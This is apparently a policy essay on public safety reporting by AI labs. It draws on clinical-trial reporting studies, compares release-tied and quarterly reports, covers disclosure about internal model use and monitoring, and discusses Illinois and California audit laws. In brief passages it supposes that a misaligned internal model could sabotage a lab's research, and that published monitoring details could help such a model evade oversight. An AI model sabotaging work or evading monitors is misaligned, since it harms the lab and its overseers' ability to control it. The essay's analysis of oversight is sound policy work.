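The rise in scores is easier to believe, although inspectors may also have become more generous once a few points could decide whether a restaurant kept its A. County inspectors did the testing and customers could read the result from the pavement, whereas AI labs mostly test themselves and give their customers 200 pages to read.

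In medical research, many results went unreported when a government required them but didn't punish missing ones. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register, normally within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials that were due to report, and on time for 41%. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they had more staff for the paperwork and more to lose.

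A regulator can also hold results that the public never sees. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared medical journals with the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 antidepressant trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and wrote up 11 as if the drug had worked. Doctors who read the journals therefore saw a much more favorable picture than the agency did. Customers of AI labs could be in the same position as those doctors if reports on AI models are confidential.

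Making researchers register their plans in advance may have worked better. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of treatments or preventive measures for heart disease. Of the 30 trials from before 2000, when registration became standard for such trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 after. Better existing treatments may explain part of the change, since a new drug has to beat them. But researchers who had named their main outcome beforehand could no longer pick whichever one looked best. No AI law yet requires labs to register the details of their tests in advance.

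### Reporting on a fixed schedule

Lawmakers tied most public reports to a model's release because labs already write system cards then. But a launch is a bad time to add work, because staff are rushing to finish and anything that could delay the release has to be done fast. If a new model would earn a lab $10 million a day and its safety report needed another week of testing, waiting could cost the lab $70 million, while the largest penalty for one violation in California is $1 million. The lab may be tempted to publish a thin report on time, and the safety researchers who write it may have to drop more useful work.

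A reporting duty tied to release also comes late for some risks. Before any customer sees a model, the lab may have used it for months to write code or train its successor. In that time, someone could steal the model, or it could sabotage the lab's research if it is badly misaligned. If release brings scrutiny that internal use doesn't, a lab also has one more reason not to release its strongest models.

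The alternative is to require a public report every three months, whatever the lab has released. Staff could plan the work, and the report could cover shelved models and those that only employees use. Outsiders would also notice a missing report, whereas they can't tell whether a lab skipped a test.

Reporting every three months would give customers less information on launch day, when many of them choose a supplier. A lab could release a model just after one report and say little about it until the next. Until then, outsiders would have to judge the new model by an older one's results, which is reasonable only if models improve gradually. If AI began to speed up its own development, there could be several large advances in capability within three months.

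Requiring a short set of results at release and a fuller report each quarter would avoid most of these problems. The state laws already set both deadlines, but the quarterly summary covers only internal use and goes only to the government. Publishing a redacted version of that summary would be a modest change. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so a lab can keep to such a schedule.

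### What labs could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs use these reports to say what work their internal models do, how long the models run without human direction, and what share of changes to the software that trains new models is reviewed by a human expert. Labs would also report how they have tested their monitoring, who can use the internal models, and what share of internal computing goes to those models.

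A reported jump in internal computing could reveal a new model to competitors long before its launch, and might push them to speed up their own research. Details about monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that labs publish broad summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest updating benchmark scores after every major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

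Labs have already disclosed some of this voluntarily. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before release, including a large improvement in hacking, and said that staff had used it widely late in its development. But publishing results like these is good publicity, and a lab has less reason to announce that its agents work for days without supervision, or that nobody reviews most of the code they write. A legal duty to disclose would matter most for those facts. Charnock and colleagues accept that even with broad summaries, a lab's reputation could suffer if regulators dislike what they find.

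### Requiring audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the outcome. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

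The Illinois law's audit covers whether a lab followed its own framework and the law's rules on release reports, redactions and misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a published summary with the underlying results and say whether the lab had left out bad ones. That would address cherry-picking more directly than anything in the California or New York laws. But the Illinois law doesn't tell auditors to repeat any tests, and it lets the developer choose the auditor.

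Gallagher thinks audits will achieve little if labs keep writing the standards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for company accounts and a government agency oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has replied to such ideas that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards now, and he sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength.

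*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safety practices and governments checking the results. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. The state has started to build that capacity. In September, according to WilmerHale, it enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create an official framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations. If those organisations gain experience before 2028, Illinois's first audits are more likely to find what a lab's own summary left out.
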